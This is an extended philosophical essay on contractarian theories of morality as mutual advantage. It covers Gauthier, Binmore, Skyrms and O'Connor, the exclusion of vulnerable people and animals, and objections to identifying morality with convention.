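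A theory of mutual advantage can object to excluding people who could contribute, since everyone could gain by including them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that, on the contractarian view, the racial and sexual contracts are irrational. But they are irrational only if the dominant group would gain more from cooperation than from force. The landowner in the earlier example got 7 bushels from forced labour and would have got only 5 from a fair bargain. Even when the dominant group benefits from including people, it may do so on terms of 7 and 3, so ending exclusion is not enough to make the terms fair.

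In *Contract and Domination* (2007), Pateman and Mills disagree about contract theory. Pateman thinks it essentially permits domination. Mills thinks it can be saved if it starts from existing injustice and asks how people should remove it. His version assumes that everyone is morally equal, so it is contractualist and does not derive its objection to domination from mutual advantage.

### What Gauthier can say

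Gauthier answers the complaint about threats with the Lockean proviso, his ban on gaining by making someone else worse off. If yellows can get 4 only by robbing greens, the bargain has to start from 0 for each group, and his formula gives each group 5. But if yellows get their 4 through greater talent, the proviso allows it and they still end up with 7.

Gauthier also uses mutual advantage to criticize personal relationships. He says that sociality "becomes a source of exploitation" when it leads people to accept practices that would make them worse off if they did not care about the others involved. This criticism applies to a wife who stays out of affection when she would do better alone. But a wife whose payoff is 3 within the marriage and 0 outside it has a self-interested reason to stay, however unequal the marriage is, so the criticism does not apply to her.

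Accidental conventions are a different problem, because they can arise without coercion. O'Connor uses this point against Nozick, who held that a distribution is just if it came about by just steps from a just starting point. In her models, people freely make requests and learn from the results, yet one group may get more for no good reason. Gauthier is in a better position than Nozick because he also has a formula for fair terms. If both parties start from 0, a split of 7 and 3 is unfair under that formula, and his narrowly compliant agents would refuse to cooperate on those terms.

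But a green who refuses alone loses 3 at every meeting and changes nothing, so she has no self-interested reason to refuse unless enough others join her or yellows respond to her disposition. The criticism rests on Gauthier's claim that equally rational people should make equal concessions. If that claim follows from rationality alone, his standard does not depend on prior morality. Thrasher's objection to symmetry suggests that it does not follow, in which case Gauthier has brought in an ideal of equality.

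### Reform as a move between equilibria

For Binmore, reform means moving from one equilibrium of the game of life to another available one. Equal division is an equilibrium, just as the split of 7 and 3 is, but moving to it is difficult. If a share *s* of greens start asking for 5, a yellow who asks for 7 gets 7(1 − *s*) on average, while one who asks for 5 always gets 5. Yellows therefore have a reason to change only when *s* is above two sevenths. Until they do, every green who asks for 5 gives up 3 at each meeting.

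O'Connor similarly argues that moral education and anti-bias training may achieve little unless enough people change what they demand. Protest can help, and so can places where members of a disadvantaged group can coordinate. Redistributing wealth may also help, because it improves the group's fallback. She expects the work of countering unfairness never to end, because people will keep noticing categories and learning what benefits them.

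Binmore's account explains which reforms could last, but stability gives no reason to prefer an equal split of 5 each to one that gives yellows 7 and greens 3. Mutual advantage gives no reason either, because yellows would lose 2. In *Natural Justice*, Binmore takes the existing social contract as the starting point for bargaining over reform, so the parties divide only the new gains. If a better tool raises the total from 10 to 12, dividing the gains equally gives yellows 8 and greens 4, so greens are better off but the gap between the groups is still 4.

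People can still appeal to their society's sense of fairness, but the social indices behind it gradually shift towards whatever bargaining power would produce. Binmore claims no higher standard than his own preference for a fairer society.

### Skyrms and changing the contract

Skyrms says in his lecture that existing social contracts "are not altogether admirable" and that we can try to change them. Evolutionary models can help by showing what keeps an unfair arrangement in place. For example, he reports that social classes can form when people choose their partners. These classes are stable if people make the best reply to how others behave, but imitation destabilizes them.

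In *Fairness and Signaling in Bargaining Games*, Popa-Wyatt, Muhlenbernd and colleagues study another weak point by letting players occasionally copy one another's tags. Equal division became much more common because disadvantaged players adopted the other group's tag, which then no longer showed who belonged to which group. This happened only if the weaker group could change its tags. When only the stronger group could, its members adopted a distinctive tag and kept their advantage. Rulers have sometimes acted to keep tags distinct, as with the sumptuary laws O'Connor cites, which stopped members of oppressed racial groups from dressing like the privileged.

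Both equal division and the unequal convention are stable in the models, so anyone who wants to use these results to make a society fairer must already have a reason to prefer equal division. Skyrms can accept this, because he never claimed to derive that reason from evolution. O'Connor's judgement that a split of 7 and 3 is unfair also comes from outside her models. It rests on the ordinary idea that a meaningless difference in colour should not decide who gets more, and a self-interested yellow agent may have no reason to accept that idea.

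## People and animals with nothing to offer

Greens who get 3 units out of 10 have a complaint about their terms, but yellows at least want a deal with them. Some people, and many animals, have nothing that anyone needs to bargain for. The argument that a morality of mutual advantage leaves them out runs as follows:

1. People have duties only under rules that benefit everyone who has to follow them.
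2. Self-interested people benefit from a rule that protects someone else only if that individual can do something for them in return, or could harm them otherwise.
3. Some people and animals can do neither.
4. Therefore nobody has any duties to them.

Philosophers call this the exclusion problem or the Vulnerability Objection, and most think a theory with such a conclusion must be wrong. Gauthier accepts the conclusion. Sugden (2019), in *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerability Objection*, quotes him as writing that animals, the unborn and people with congenital disabilities "fall beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality". In a passage quoted by Van Schoelandt (2022) in *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage*, Gauthier advises readers who find this counterintuitive to trust the theory over their intuitions.

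### Who is left out

Hume describes the extreme case in *Of Justice*, where he imagines rational creatures living among us who are too weak in body and mind ever to resist us or make us feel their resentment. He says the laws of humanity would bind us to "give gentle usage to these creatures", but justice would not restrain us, and they could own nothing that we chose to take. Hume thinks animals are in this position. He adds that European settlers were tempted to see the native peoples of the Americas in the same way, and threw off all restraints of justice and even of humanity in dealing with them.

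Sugden finds it hard to know how Hume would support the charge of injustice. The obvious answer, that the settlers underestimated native peoples' ability to trade and fight, makes the injustice depend on the balance of arms. By that reasoning, a conqueror with good enough weapons would have made no mistake.

The argument does not exclude most disabled people, who contribute a great deal. Eriksson (2022), in *Sharing with the vulnerable?*, says it excludes people who need more from the common stock than they can add to it, because including them leaves everyone else with less. Sheep, by contrast, are very useful to farmers, but a farmer can take their wool and meat without their agreement. A sheepdog may work better if its owner treats it kindly, but this gives the owner a reason to be kind only while the dog can work.

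People who will live two centuries from now can neither help nor harm us, although we can ruin their soil and climate. Generations overlap, so parents who want help in old age have a reason to leave their children something, and the children will later have the same reason. These incentives discourage only harms that appear while both generations are alive, so they don't discourage leaving behind waste that will stay sealed for three hundred years and then leak.

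### Big and Little

Suppose that two men, Big and Little, can each make either one happy day for himself or two for the other. If both look after themselves, each gets one happy day, and if both give, each gets two. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma with equal stakes, and Gauthier's case for cooperation applies to it. But Big can also make three happy days for himself by burning Little alive. Since Big cares only about himself, he prefers this to the two days he would get from cooperating.

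The most Little could offer is to give every time while Big keeps making his own day. Big would then have three days and Little none. Big gets the same from the fire, so no agreement benefits them both. If burning Little were worth 2½ days, Little could save himself only by giving every time while Big gave less than half the time, which would leave Little with less than the one day he could have made alone. If Little could do nothing for Big, Big would gain by burning him whenever the fire was worth more than one day.

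Gauthier's proviso would forbid the fire, but Big has no reason to accept the proviso unless he expects to gain by cooperating with Little, and he doesn't. The folk theorem doesn't protect Little either, because it guarantees players only what the others cannot take from them, and Big can take everything. People behind a veil of ignorance would forbid the fire. With an equal chance of being either man, they could expect 2 days from mutual giving and at most 1½ from the fire, even if being burned alive counted as no worse than zero. But Gauthier's bargainers know who they are. Humans might one day be in Little's position relative to far more capable AI systems.

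### Dependence as a normal part of life

The best-known critics argue that the theory is wrong about ordinary human life as well as about a few unusual cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this criticism through Allen Buchanan (not the economist James Buchanan) and Eva Kittay. Buchanan pointed out that who can contribute depends on how a society organizes its work. Someone who cannot climb stairs has no disadvantage in a building with ramps. Before people can exclude anyone for being unproductive, they have to choose a scheme of cooperation, and that choice seems to be a matter of justice.

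Kittay's *Love's Labor* (1999) extends the problem to people who look after dependents. A mother who cares full time for a severely disabled son has less to offer other people and is less free to refuse a bad deal. A contract among independent adults will therefore tend to give too little weight to her needs as well as his. Everyone is also dependent in early childhood, and most people become dependent again near the end of life.

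In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), Martha Nussbaum argues that contract theories confuse the people who make the principles of justice with the people the principles are for. These theories treat the two groups as the same, so the principles don't protect anyone who cannot take part in the bargaining. Yet a parliament can pass laws to protect infants or horses, even though they cannot be members. Nussbaum applies this objection to disabled people, animals and the citizens of poor countries.

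A contractarian can agree with much of this and still ask what reason self-interested people have to act on it. On this view, ramps are worth building if the people they bring in add more than the ramps cost. Eriksson observes that redesigning a society is expensive and that whether it is worthwhile will vary from case to case. The replies below are attempts to find a more dependable reason.

### Insurance against disability

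Lawrence Becker argued in 2005 that healthy people have good reason to include disabled people. Many disabled people already contribute, and many others could if society paid for rehabilitation or better equipment. Their work would then repay the cost. For those who could never repay it, Becker proposes a mutually advantageous insurance scheme that guarantees a dignified standard of care to anyone who needs it. Everyone has a reason to join because they might have an accident themselves.

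The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that healthy people would not agree to premiums that also cover people who are already disabled. Suppose care costs $100,000 a year and one healthy person in a hundred will come to need it. A hundred healthy people can insure one another for $1,000 each. If they also cover two disabled people who cannot pay, the premium rises to $3,000, and the healthy members get nothing for the extra $2,000. Everyone would accept equal premiums if they did not yet know their own condition, but that would require a veil of ignorance, which contractarians like Gauthier have given up.

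Insurance therefore protects people who become disabled after joining. Prospective parents might also insure against the cost of raising a disabled child, so the scheme could cover some people disabled from birth, but not those whose parents did not or could not buy a policy. It does nothing for animals or future people, since no one alive today is at risk of becoming either.

### Trust and affection as contributions

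Anita Silvers and Leslie Francis (2005) count trust as a contribution to cooperation. Cooperation takes less effort when people trust one another, because they have less need to guard against cheats. Disabled people who rely on carers can decide to put aside their fear of neglect, and this helps create a climate of trust from which everyone gains.

Trust is valuable, but this reply works only if the trust of disabled people is worth more to others than their care costs. Eriksson doubts that it is, because people don't have to be disabled to trust others. Disabled people also differ in temperament, like everyone else, and some will be suspicious or bad-tempered. The reply covers only people who can form and show trust, and those with the most severe cognitive disabilities may be unable to do either. The reply might protect a trusting dog, but not a wild animal or anyone not yet born.

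Eriksson has a stronger objection to the related idea that dependent people repay their carers with love. If a woman's food depends on making her carer feel loved, the carer can abuse her and still expect affection, because she risks losing her food if she withholds it. She could also go hungry through no fault of her own if her carer were someone nobody could love.

Another suggestion is to require a smaller contribution from people before morality covers them. Sisson and DeNicolo (2014) count leaving other people in peace as a contribution, which almost anyone can make. But they say explicitly that it earns no share of resources, and someone who cannot work still needs food. There is also little reason to reward people for keeping the peace if they could not have broken it.

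### Protection through other people's preferences

Andrew Cohen tries to include animals in morality through the preferences of people who are already parties to the agreement. In his example, Bob will make an agreement with Jane only if she grants moral standing to his dog, Rosko. Jane wants the agreement, so she accepts. If she later hurts Rosko, she wrongs Bob, and Cohen argues that she also wrongs Rosko, because she agreed to respect him as having moral standing of his own.

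Julia Tanner (2013) replies that this standing depends entirely on what the contractors happen to care about. They may protect dogs but not pigs, and dogs only until it becomes inconvenient. Eriksson makes a similar point about disabled people. Most parents love their children but usually die first, and not everyone then finds a friend or partner who cares as much.

Bob's affection for Rosko also weakens his bargaining position, because Jane can ask for better terms in return for sparing Rosko. How well Rosko fares then depends on how much Bob can concede. Gauthier left such preferences out of the bargain partly because they expose people to exploitation. And if the parties' affection for outsiders counts, it is hard to see why their hatred of outsiders should not count too. Someone might then refuse to cooperate unless the others agreed to persecute a minority.

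Cohen's reply therefore covers pets, loved relatives and any future people the living care about, perhaps their grandchildren. It leaves out most farm animals, strangers in the distant future and people nobody loves, including Little in the story as told.

### Vanderschraaf's game

Peter Vanderschraaf (2011), in *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable*, argues that the objection assumes that only people who contribute to the benefits of cooperation may share in them. He calls this assumption the Contribution Requirement and thinks a theory of mutual advantage can do without it. In his view, it is enough that everyone who can contribute does, and that those who contribute are better off than they would be without the rules.

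He supports this with a repeated game, which he developed further in his book *Strategic Justice*. As Eriksson describes it, a provider, who produces a good, and a recipient are paired at random in each round. An active recipient can destroy the good if the provider offers too little, as in the ultimatum game. An inactive recipient can do nothing, as in the dictator game. People move among the three roles at random, so a provider in one round may be an inactive recipient in the next.

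The players follow a rule of sharing equally with anyone innocent. A provider who offers less than half to an innocent person becomes guilty. Other providers then give the guilty person nothing, and active recipients reject even a generous offer from that person. Others therefore punish a provider who cheats a helpless recipient, even though the recipient cannot. Sharing with everyone is an equilibrium, and it leaves the players better off than a rule of sharing only with active recipients.

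Vanderschraaf also considers someone who, as a provider, meets only inactive recipients, and so has the most to lose from sharing with them. Even this person gains from the rule if inactive more than 29.29 per cent of the time. The figure can be reproduced by assuming that a portion's value is the square root of its size, so the whole good is worth 1 and half is worth about 0.71. Leaving out active recipients, a person who is inactive for a fraction *q* of the rounds is a provider in the rest. This person gets 0.71 in every round if everyone shares and an average of 1 − *q* if nobody does, so sharing is better when *q* is above 0.29.

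Eriksson's objection is that the players have a third option. They could share with people who are temporarily inactive and exclude those who always will be. In the same simplified game, let ordinary people be inactive in 45 per cent of rounds, and let there be one permanently inactive person for every ten of them. Average payoffs are then:

| Rule | Ordinary person | Permanently inactive person |
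|---|---|---|
| **Share with nobody** | 0.55 | 0 |
| **Share with everyone** | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| **Share only with the temporarily inactive** | 0.74 | 0 |

Sharing with everyone is much better for ordinary people than not sharing at all, but excluding the permanently inactive is better still. The players could enforce that rule with the same punishments if they counted as innocent anyone who excludes the permanently inactive. They would only need to know who is permanently inactive, which Eriksson thinks is usually easy to tell. Someone could therefore lose their claim to justice because a better diagnostic test showed that they were permanently inactive.

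Van Schoelandt separates three complaints against theories of mutual advantage: that they cannot protect the vulnerable, that they do not guarantee protection, and that they probably won't provide it. Vanderschraaf's game answers the first complaint. Van Schoelandt concedes that no such theory can guarantee protection, and says its defenders must argue that a guarantee is too much to ask. How likely protection is remains an open question, and depends on facts such as how easily people can identify the permanently vulnerable.

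The folk theorem makes the possibility of a generous equilibrium less surprising, because a society could equally sustain a rule that punishes people for feeding the disabled. Vanderschraaf would need a further argument to show that self-interested people would *choose* the generous equilibrium. Eriksson argues that dropping the Contribution Requirement because its results are unjust means relying on a standard of justice that does not come from mutual advantage. Vanderschraaf had himself criticized Gauthier for building property rights into the starting point of the bargain.

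Without the Contribution Requirement, the rules can cover anyone. Vanderschraaf thinks they might even require people to extend the benefits of justice to embryos and some animals, and concludes that the real danger for the theory is being "too inclusive". The game allows this protection but doesn't require it, so whether a particular animal or disabled person is protected depends on which equilibrium a society has reached.

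### Moehler's two levels

Michael Moehler (2019) limits the role of mutual advantage by combining two levels of morality. His theory is meant for societies whose members disagree deeply, and some of whom may have no moral commitments in the ordinary sense. The first level is traditional morality, which includes whatever ideals of fairness, care or equality people share. If they share enough of these ideals, they can use them to settle disputes. The second level is purely instrumental and applies when shared ideals can't settle a dispute and the parties would otherwise fight.

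Moehler's rule for such conflicts is the weak principle of universalization, which *Morals From Rationality Alone?* describes as Nash's bargaining solution with a floor. If the disputed goods allow, each party starts from at least a minimum standard of living, and the parties divide the rest according to their bargaining power. The two groups dividing 10 units got 7 and 3 under Nash's rule, because one could secure 4 alone and the other nothing. If a minimum standard of living requires 2 units, the weaker group starts from 2 instead of 0, and the split becomes 6 and 4.

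The stronger party accepts the floor because desperate people are dangerous. Following Hobbes, Moehler assumes in *Contractarianism* that people are roughly equal by nature, in the sense that the weakest can kill the strongest by stealth or with the help of others. This gives the rich a reason to feed poor people who have little to offer if they are still capable of violence, but not to feed someone who cannot lift a weapon and has no allies.

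Severely disabled people, animals and future generations therefore have to rely on the first level. Where nearly everyone agrees that disabled people deserve care, that level protects them well, and nobody has to show that the care benefits those who give it. Animals are worse off because people disagree deeply about them. If farmers and defenders of animals came close to violence, Moehler's principle would divide the disputed goods between the two sides. The animals would benefit only as far as their defenders had bargaining power, as Rosko benefits through Bob.

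### Leaving the rest to sympathy

The remaining option is to accept that mutual advantage creates no duties to such individuals, and to say that people have duties to them for other reasons. This was Hume's view, and Sugden defends it. For Hume, a father's duty to look after his children comes from natural affection, and a rich man's duty to relieve the destitute comes from humanity. Sugden thinks these duties are as strict as the duty to repay a debt, and differ from it only in the feelings that produce them. They need not be left to private charity. In Hume's Britain, the law required every parish to relieve its destitute inhabitants out of local taxes.

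Sugden also explains how sympathy and mutual advantage can work together. Before the welfare state, workers in some British communities held a collection whenever one of them fell ill. In his model of this custom, workers who pay when they should are in good standing, and only those in good standing get help. The group can also include a few members who fall ill like the others but can never pay. If the group always treats them as in good standing, everyone who can pay still has a reason to do so, as long as there are not too many members who can't.

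This is close to Vanderschraaf's game, but Sugden denies that healthy workers and permanently disabled members benefit each other. Such a custom might start between two healthy workers, but it would not start between a healthy worker and a permanently disabled one. He suggests that people extend the rule for psychological reasons, because it is a small step from "everyone who is well should pay" to "everyone who is well should pay if they can", and it would be inhumane to turn away a neighbour who cannot pay. Eriksson adds that people could have evolved a habit of sharing with anyone in need, because for much of human history, working out who would never recover may have taken more effort than it saved.

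These explanations are more convincing than attempts to prove that helping always pays. They suit Hume better than Gauthier, because the people Hume describes already feel sympathy. Gauthier wanted a morality that would bind people whatever they cared about, and Big does not care about Little. Even on Hume's view, the weak are safe only as far as the sympathy of the strong extends. By his own account, the settlers in the Americas had abandoned both justice and humanity.

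## Whether mutual advantage is what morality is

Hume could leave the weak to the care of humanity because he thought justice was only one part of morality. Anyone who accepts the identity claim has no other part to turn to. People often defend this claim with evidence for something weaker, so it helps to keep three claims apart:

- **Explanation:** people have moral norms because those norms solve problems of cooperation and division.
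- **Justification:** people have reason to obey moral norms because everyone gains from having them.
- **Identity:** moral norms are nothing more than such solutions.

Someone can accept the explanation and reject the justification. Perhaps gentlemen fought duels because a man who refused a challenge lost his friends and his credit, but that gives nobody today a reason to duel. Someone can also accept the justification and reject the identity claim, if they think that honesty benefits the honest person but that lying would be wrong even if it didn't.

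### Who claims what

Gauthier's main claim is about justification. He starts from the traditional idea of morality as an "impartial constraint on the pursuit of individual interest" and asks what reason a self-interested person has to accept the constraint. Svejda (2010) explains in *Irrelevance and Evaluation* that Gauthier thinks a moral claim is justified if self-interested people would agree to it, and that many existing moral claims fail this test. So he accepts that some of what people call moral doesn't solve a problem of cooperation, but thinks those parts have no authority over a rational person. This comes close to the identity claim, but it is about the morality we should keep, not the one we have.

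In his lecture, Binmore calls his theory descriptive and says that he has "no source of moral authority at all", though he thinks nobody else has one either. But he also has a view about what morality is. In The Independent's *Morality is just social convention*, he sides with Glaucon and Hume against Plato and Kant, and says that if we could free ourselves from all cultural prejudices, morality would no longer mean anything to us.

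This identifies morality with convention, which is not quite the same as mutual advantage. Duelling can be an equilibrium, because a man does best to fight if others will shun him for refusing, even if everyone would be better off without the custom. Duelling was therefore part of the morality of a society that practised it if morality is convention, but not if morality is mutual advantage.

Skyrms claims only to explain. He says that evolutionary analysis "does not tell you what to do". Following John Dewey, who thought Darwin would influence philosophy by raising new questions, he asks how the social contracts we observe could have evolved and which others are possible. He calls some features of existing contracts admirable and others despicable, but he doesn't derive those judgements from his models.

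### The argument from explanatory success

The best argument for the identity claim is an analogy with chemistry. Chemists concluded that water is H₂O because this explained how water behaves, without having to show that the word "water" had always meant H₂O. If mutual advantage explains the main features of morality, perhaps we should likewise conclude that morality is mutual advantage.

Mutual advantage explains a good deal of morality. People repay favours, resent cheats and keep promises most readily to those who keep theirs, much as we would expect if these habits let them cooperate. Mutual advantage also explains why morality usually asks for limited sacrifices. Suppose that whenever two people meet, one of them can give up 5 units of benefit to bring the other 6. Someone who wanted the largest total benefit would always tell the first person to do it. Self-interested people would accept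 a rule requiring it only if each of them expected to be the receiver in more than five of every eleven meetings. This fits the common view that we owe more help to neighbours, whose help we may need, than to strangers far away.

Morality also seems to bind people who don't care about others, and this is much harder to explain. Ripstein says in *Gauthier's Liberal Individual* (1989) that Gauthier wants a morality that is "categorical and enforceable", where "categorical" means that it binds people whatever they want. If all reasons come from a person's desires, it is hard to see what reason someone without sympathy has to be moral. If some reasons don't come from desires, philosophers have to explain where they do come from and how we know about them. Gauthier thinks this puts morality in a foundational crisis that only contractarianism can resolve. Everyone already thinks about how to get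 what they want, and he tries to show that accepting moral constraints is part of doing that well.

This is an impressive amount to get from so few assumptions. But if morality were mutual advantage in the way that water is H₂O, mutual advantage would account for every moral duty, and it does not account for duties to those who have nothing to offer. It also has trouble with some cases where everyone can trade. Gauthier calls a perfectly competitive market a "morally free zone", because people in it benefit one another without restraining themselves. Suppose a drought raises the price of bread in such a market, and a labourer can no longer earn enough to feed his family. Nobody has cheated or threatened him, and each of his trades leaves both sides better off. Gauthier could ask whether the labourer had a fair starting point, but if the labourer did have one, then on Gauthier's account no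 moral question remains, though most people would think one does.

Jan Narveson, who defends a contractarian form of libertarianism in *The Libertarian Idea* (1988), would not regard this as a counterexample. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he says we have reason to accept morality because we are "vulnerable to the depredations of others" and because we can all gain from cooperating. Contractarians who mainly stress the first reason tend to favor a small set of rules against interference. Narveson also distrusts appeals to intuition, since people with opposite intuitions cannot settle a dispute by reporting them. A rule has to benefit each person it binds, and a dissenter gains nothing from being told that most people disagree with him.

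Someone who wants to know which rules are justified can reasonably treat every mismatch between mutual advantage and ordinary morality as a mistake in ordinary morality. But this weakens the argument from explanatory success, which counts the match between the two as evidence. Someone who uses that argument cannot also dismiss every mismatch, because the rules that remained would match mutual advantage whether or not the theory was true.

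### Where norms come from and what moral claims mean

Even a complete history of moral norms might not tell us what people mean when they call something wrong. Binmore separates the function of a behaviour from what goes on in the animal. Songbirds sing in early spring because singing settles, without a fight, who holds which territory, but the birds "neither know nor care" about that. Likewise, people may have learned to count because it helped them keep track of debts, but "seven and five make twelve" is not a claim about debts, and it would be true even if believing it did nobody any good.

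Some claims depend entirely on convention. A piece of paper is a banknote only because people treat it as one. In Binmore's example of a moral rule that depends on convention, driving on the right was immoral in Sweden until 1967, when the country switched from driving on the left. According to the *Review of "Natural Justice" by Ken Binmore* (2024), Binmore has to say that driving on the wrong side is immoral because society can effectively punish drivers who do it, and he cannot say that it is immoral because it gets people killed, since that would be a universal standard.

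The example seems to count against him. Convention settles which side a driver should use, but driving into oncoming traffic is wrong mainly because it may kill people, and this was as true before 1967 as after.

Children draw a similar distinction early. Judith Smetana (1981) found that preschool children tended to think hitting would be wrong even if their school had no rule against it, but did not think the same about putting toys away in the wrong place. Adults are less consistent. Daniel Kelly and colleagues (2007) asked people about a ship's officer who has a sailor whipped, and far more of them found the whipping acceptable when the story was set 300 years ago, when whipping was legal and customary, than when it was set in the present.

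Binmore could answer that people misunderstand their own norms. He admires J. L. Mackie's *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), which argues that people who make ordinary moral judgements claim an objective authority that nothing has, so their judgements are false. If Mackie is right, people who call an act wrong don't merely mean that it breaks a mutually advantageous rule, because acts often do break such rules and the judgement would then often be true. Mackie's view therefore rules out the claim that morality is mutual advantage as an account of what moral words mean. Someone could still defend that claim as a discovery about what morality is, just as chemists discovered that water is H₂O although nobody before them had meant H₂O by "water".

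### The wrong kind of reason

Suppose a man finds a stranger asleep in an alley, cares nothing about him, beats him up for fun and gets away with it. On Gauthier's theory, the man's mistake was to have the wrong disposition. He could have expected to do better as someone who leaves strangers alone, because other people would have been readier to cooperate with him. The stranger's pain matters only because the stranger would have demanded protection from it as a condition of cooperating. This makes the attacker's fault much like failing to save for old age, whereas most people would say his fault is what he did to the stranger.

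H. A. Prichard raised the general problem in "Does Moral Philosophy Rest on a Mistake?" (1912). If you prove to someone that keeping promises is in his interest, you may make him *want* to keep them, but you have not shown that he ought to. Nicholas Southwood makes a related objection to theories in the tradition of Hobbes, which he says give an "implausibly personal and partial characterization of the moral point of view" (quoted in Bocchiola 2015). He also objects to Kantian theories, because he thinks they build too much into the idea of practical reason. In his own theory, morality depends on what perfectly rational people would agree to if they saw themselves as making rules together that they would all have to live under.

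A contractarian can reply by separating the reasons for having a practice from the reasons people give within it, as Rawls did in "Two Concepts of Rules" (1955). A batter in baseball cannot ask for a fourth strike on the ground that it would be best on the whole, even if the rules exist because they make a good game. Similarly, Ann should keep her promise to Ben because she promised, without working out whether keeping it benefits her. The man in the alley should have thought about the stranger's injuries, because the rule against assault exists to prevent injuries.

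This gives people the right thoughts, but the rule against assault still protects the stranger only because he had something to bargain with. A company might bargain just as successfully for a rule against altering its logo. Self-interested people would then have the same basic reason to accept both rules, even though companies feel no pain. It is hard to believe that this reason explains why both assault and altering a logo are wrong.

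Gauthier's better reply is that he is answering a different question. Anyone who cares about the stranger already has a reason not to hurt him, and Gauthier doesn't ask them to give it up. He asks what reason someone who *doesn't* care could have. If reasons depend on what people want, the stranger's pain in itself gives the attacker no reason to stop. Svejda prefers moral rationalism, the view that morality itself provides good reasons for action, and suggests that it may not be a moral philosopher's job to answer the skeptic. A moral rationalist can say that the attacker had a reason to stop and ignored it, but probably couldn't persuade him of this.

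The objection therefore does not refute the justification claim. A prudential reason not to attack people is still a reason, if Gauthier is right that such constraint is rational. But the objection does defeat the identity claim, because an account of what morality is should include what makes assault wrong, and assault is not wrong because the attacker loses future partners.

Gauthier's answer to the skeptic is also incomplete. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anita Superson argues that he answers only the skeptic who asks "why should I be moral?" He does not answer someone who denies that there are any moral truths, or someone who behaves morally but sees no need for moral motives, such as a man who leaves strangers alone purely to protect his prospects.

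### Guilt

Suppose Ann promises to give, waits until Ben has given, and then secretly takes. If she feels guilty, her guilt is about Ben. It makes her want to confess or make it up to him, and it may get worse when she realizes that he will never find out. If she had only been imprudent, she would have cause to be annoyed with herself and worried about the future, as she might be after a bad investment. Other people also resent a cheat, whereas they may pity someone who ruins his own health by ignoring his doctor.

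Mutual advantage can explain why people feel guilt. Someone who would feel terrible after cheating is a safer partner, and if others can partly see this, they will choose her more often. Her guilt would reassure them much less if it arose only when cheating turned out badly for her. But guilt could be just as useful if she were wrong to think she had harmed or wronged her partner, so its usefulness doesn't establish that she deserves to feel it.

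A contractarian can explain why Ann wrongs Ben by breaking her promise to him by pointing out that they had a fair agreement and that he did his part. This seems right as far as it goes, because the wrong in breaking a promise has a lot to do with the agreement. The explanation works less well when one man attacks another in an alley. If the attacker came to feel guilty, he would be thinking of the man he hurt, and he would not need to believe that they had any agreement, real or imaginary.

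### The reformer who condemns everyone's conventions

An abolitionist in Virginia in 1750 condemned a practice that most powerful people around him accepted. In his article for The Independent, Binmore says that he would probably have been ready to keep slaves in Virginia before the Civil War, and that there is no standpoint outside all cultures from which to judge them. The usual objection to such views, given in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism*, is that they make slavery just by the norms of a slave society and leave people no basis for criticizing their own conventions.

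Binmore holds that Swedes who wanted to switch to driving on the right wanted it to become moral, and were not claiming that it was already more moral. This fits the Swedish reform, because neither side of the road is better in itself, but it does not fit abolitionists, who thought that slavery was already wrong and that slaveholders were already wronging the people they held.

Binmore answers that reformers should begin with what is feasible. He doubts that an abolitionist could have achieved anything in the ancient world, where even Aristotle regarded barbarians as slaves by nature. He may be correct, but a protester who achieves nothing can still be right. Binmore also treats a reformer's hopes as preferences, which people who share them can act on "just because that is what we want to do". This is consistent, but it means that the abolitionist and the slaveholder differed only in what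 they wanted.

A better conventionalist reply is that people often use one principle they accept to criticize another. American abolitionists quoted the Declaration of Independence and the Golden Rule to people who professed to believe in both. Much successful reform works like this, and it needs no standpoint outside the culture. But on this account, the abolitionists were right only because slaveholders had inconsistent principles. If slaveholders had believed consistently in natural slavery, the abolitionists would have had nothing to appeal to. Hédoin's *Naturalism and Moral Conventionalism* argues that Binmore's theory is vulnerable to moral skepticism and considers whether conventionalism could answer it.

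Gauthier is in a stronger position, because his standard does not depend on what people currently believe. A reformer can use it to argue that rational people would never have agreed to the existing terms from a starting point free of coercion. The abolitionist could make this argument to all of Virginia, although a slaveholder who profited from force might have no self-interested reason to listen. The reformer poses no problem for Skyrms, because he does not offer his models as a standard of right and wrong.

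### Whether believing the theory would do harm

Some people find Binmore's view dispiriting and fear that morality would suffer if everyone believed it. Binmore compares them to religious believers who expect life to fall apart without God. He says that people who lose their faith usually find that daily life goes on as before and that they are no less kind than their neighbours. His model is Hume, who lived well without believing in the supernatural and stayed cheerful on his deathbed. Binmore adds that discovering that the stories we told about our feelings are fables does not make the feelings any less fine.

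That may well be true of people like Hume, who already had generous feelings. It is less reassuring about someone who keeps promises only because he believes he has a duty to. In any case, whether a theory of morality is harmful doesn't determine whether it is true, so Hume's example doesn't help to decide whether morality is only convention.

### Gauthier's liberal individual

A morality of mutual advantage can also seem to suit cold people who cooperate grudgingly and do as little as they can get away with. Gauthier responds near the end of *Morals by Agreement* by describing what he calls the liberal individual. He thinks people who work together on fair terms come to value both their partners and the shared activity. Players in an orchestra, for instance, make music that none of them could make alone, and they may come to care about the orchestra for its own sake. Self-interest remains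 a test of whether the arrangement exploits anyone. Once the arrangement passes that test, people can become attached to one another without being taken advantage of.

If Ann comes to care about Ben in this way, she will refuse to cheat him for his own sake, which is the right kind of reason. This answers the complaint that contractarians must be cold well, at least if people's feelings usually develop as Gauthier expects. But in his theory, the rule against cheating still rests on an agreement that ignores such feelings, and some people may never develop them.

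The liberal individual also differs greatly from the people who make that agreement. Gauthier's bargainers have no concern for one another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Donald Hubin objected in 1991 that real people do care about one another, and so may be unwilling to comply with terms designed for people who don't. Gauthier also wants the parties to imagine themselves before any society or morality existed, so that existing moral ideas don't bias the result. Svejda similarly objects that a person without anything society had given her would be a stranger to us, and that it is unclear why the rules she would choose should matter to us.

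This objection becomes stronger the more Ann's friendships and loyalties shape what she wants. It threatens Gauthier's justification as well as the identity claim, because he needs the imaginary agreement to give real people a reason to act.

### Calling it cooperation

One way to keep what these theories do well is to treat them as theories of cooperation and use "morality" for something wider that includes caring about others for their own sake. Hume similarly distinguishes justice from humanity, and Scanlon treats what people owe to each other as only one part of what we call morality.

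Skyrms could accept this change without giving anything up. Binmore would have to give up his general remarks about right and wrong, but he could keep his theory of fairness. Both could still explain much of everyday moral life, such as taking turns, returning favours and turning up on time. In these matters, people think about reputation and reciprocity more than moral philosophers tend to admit.

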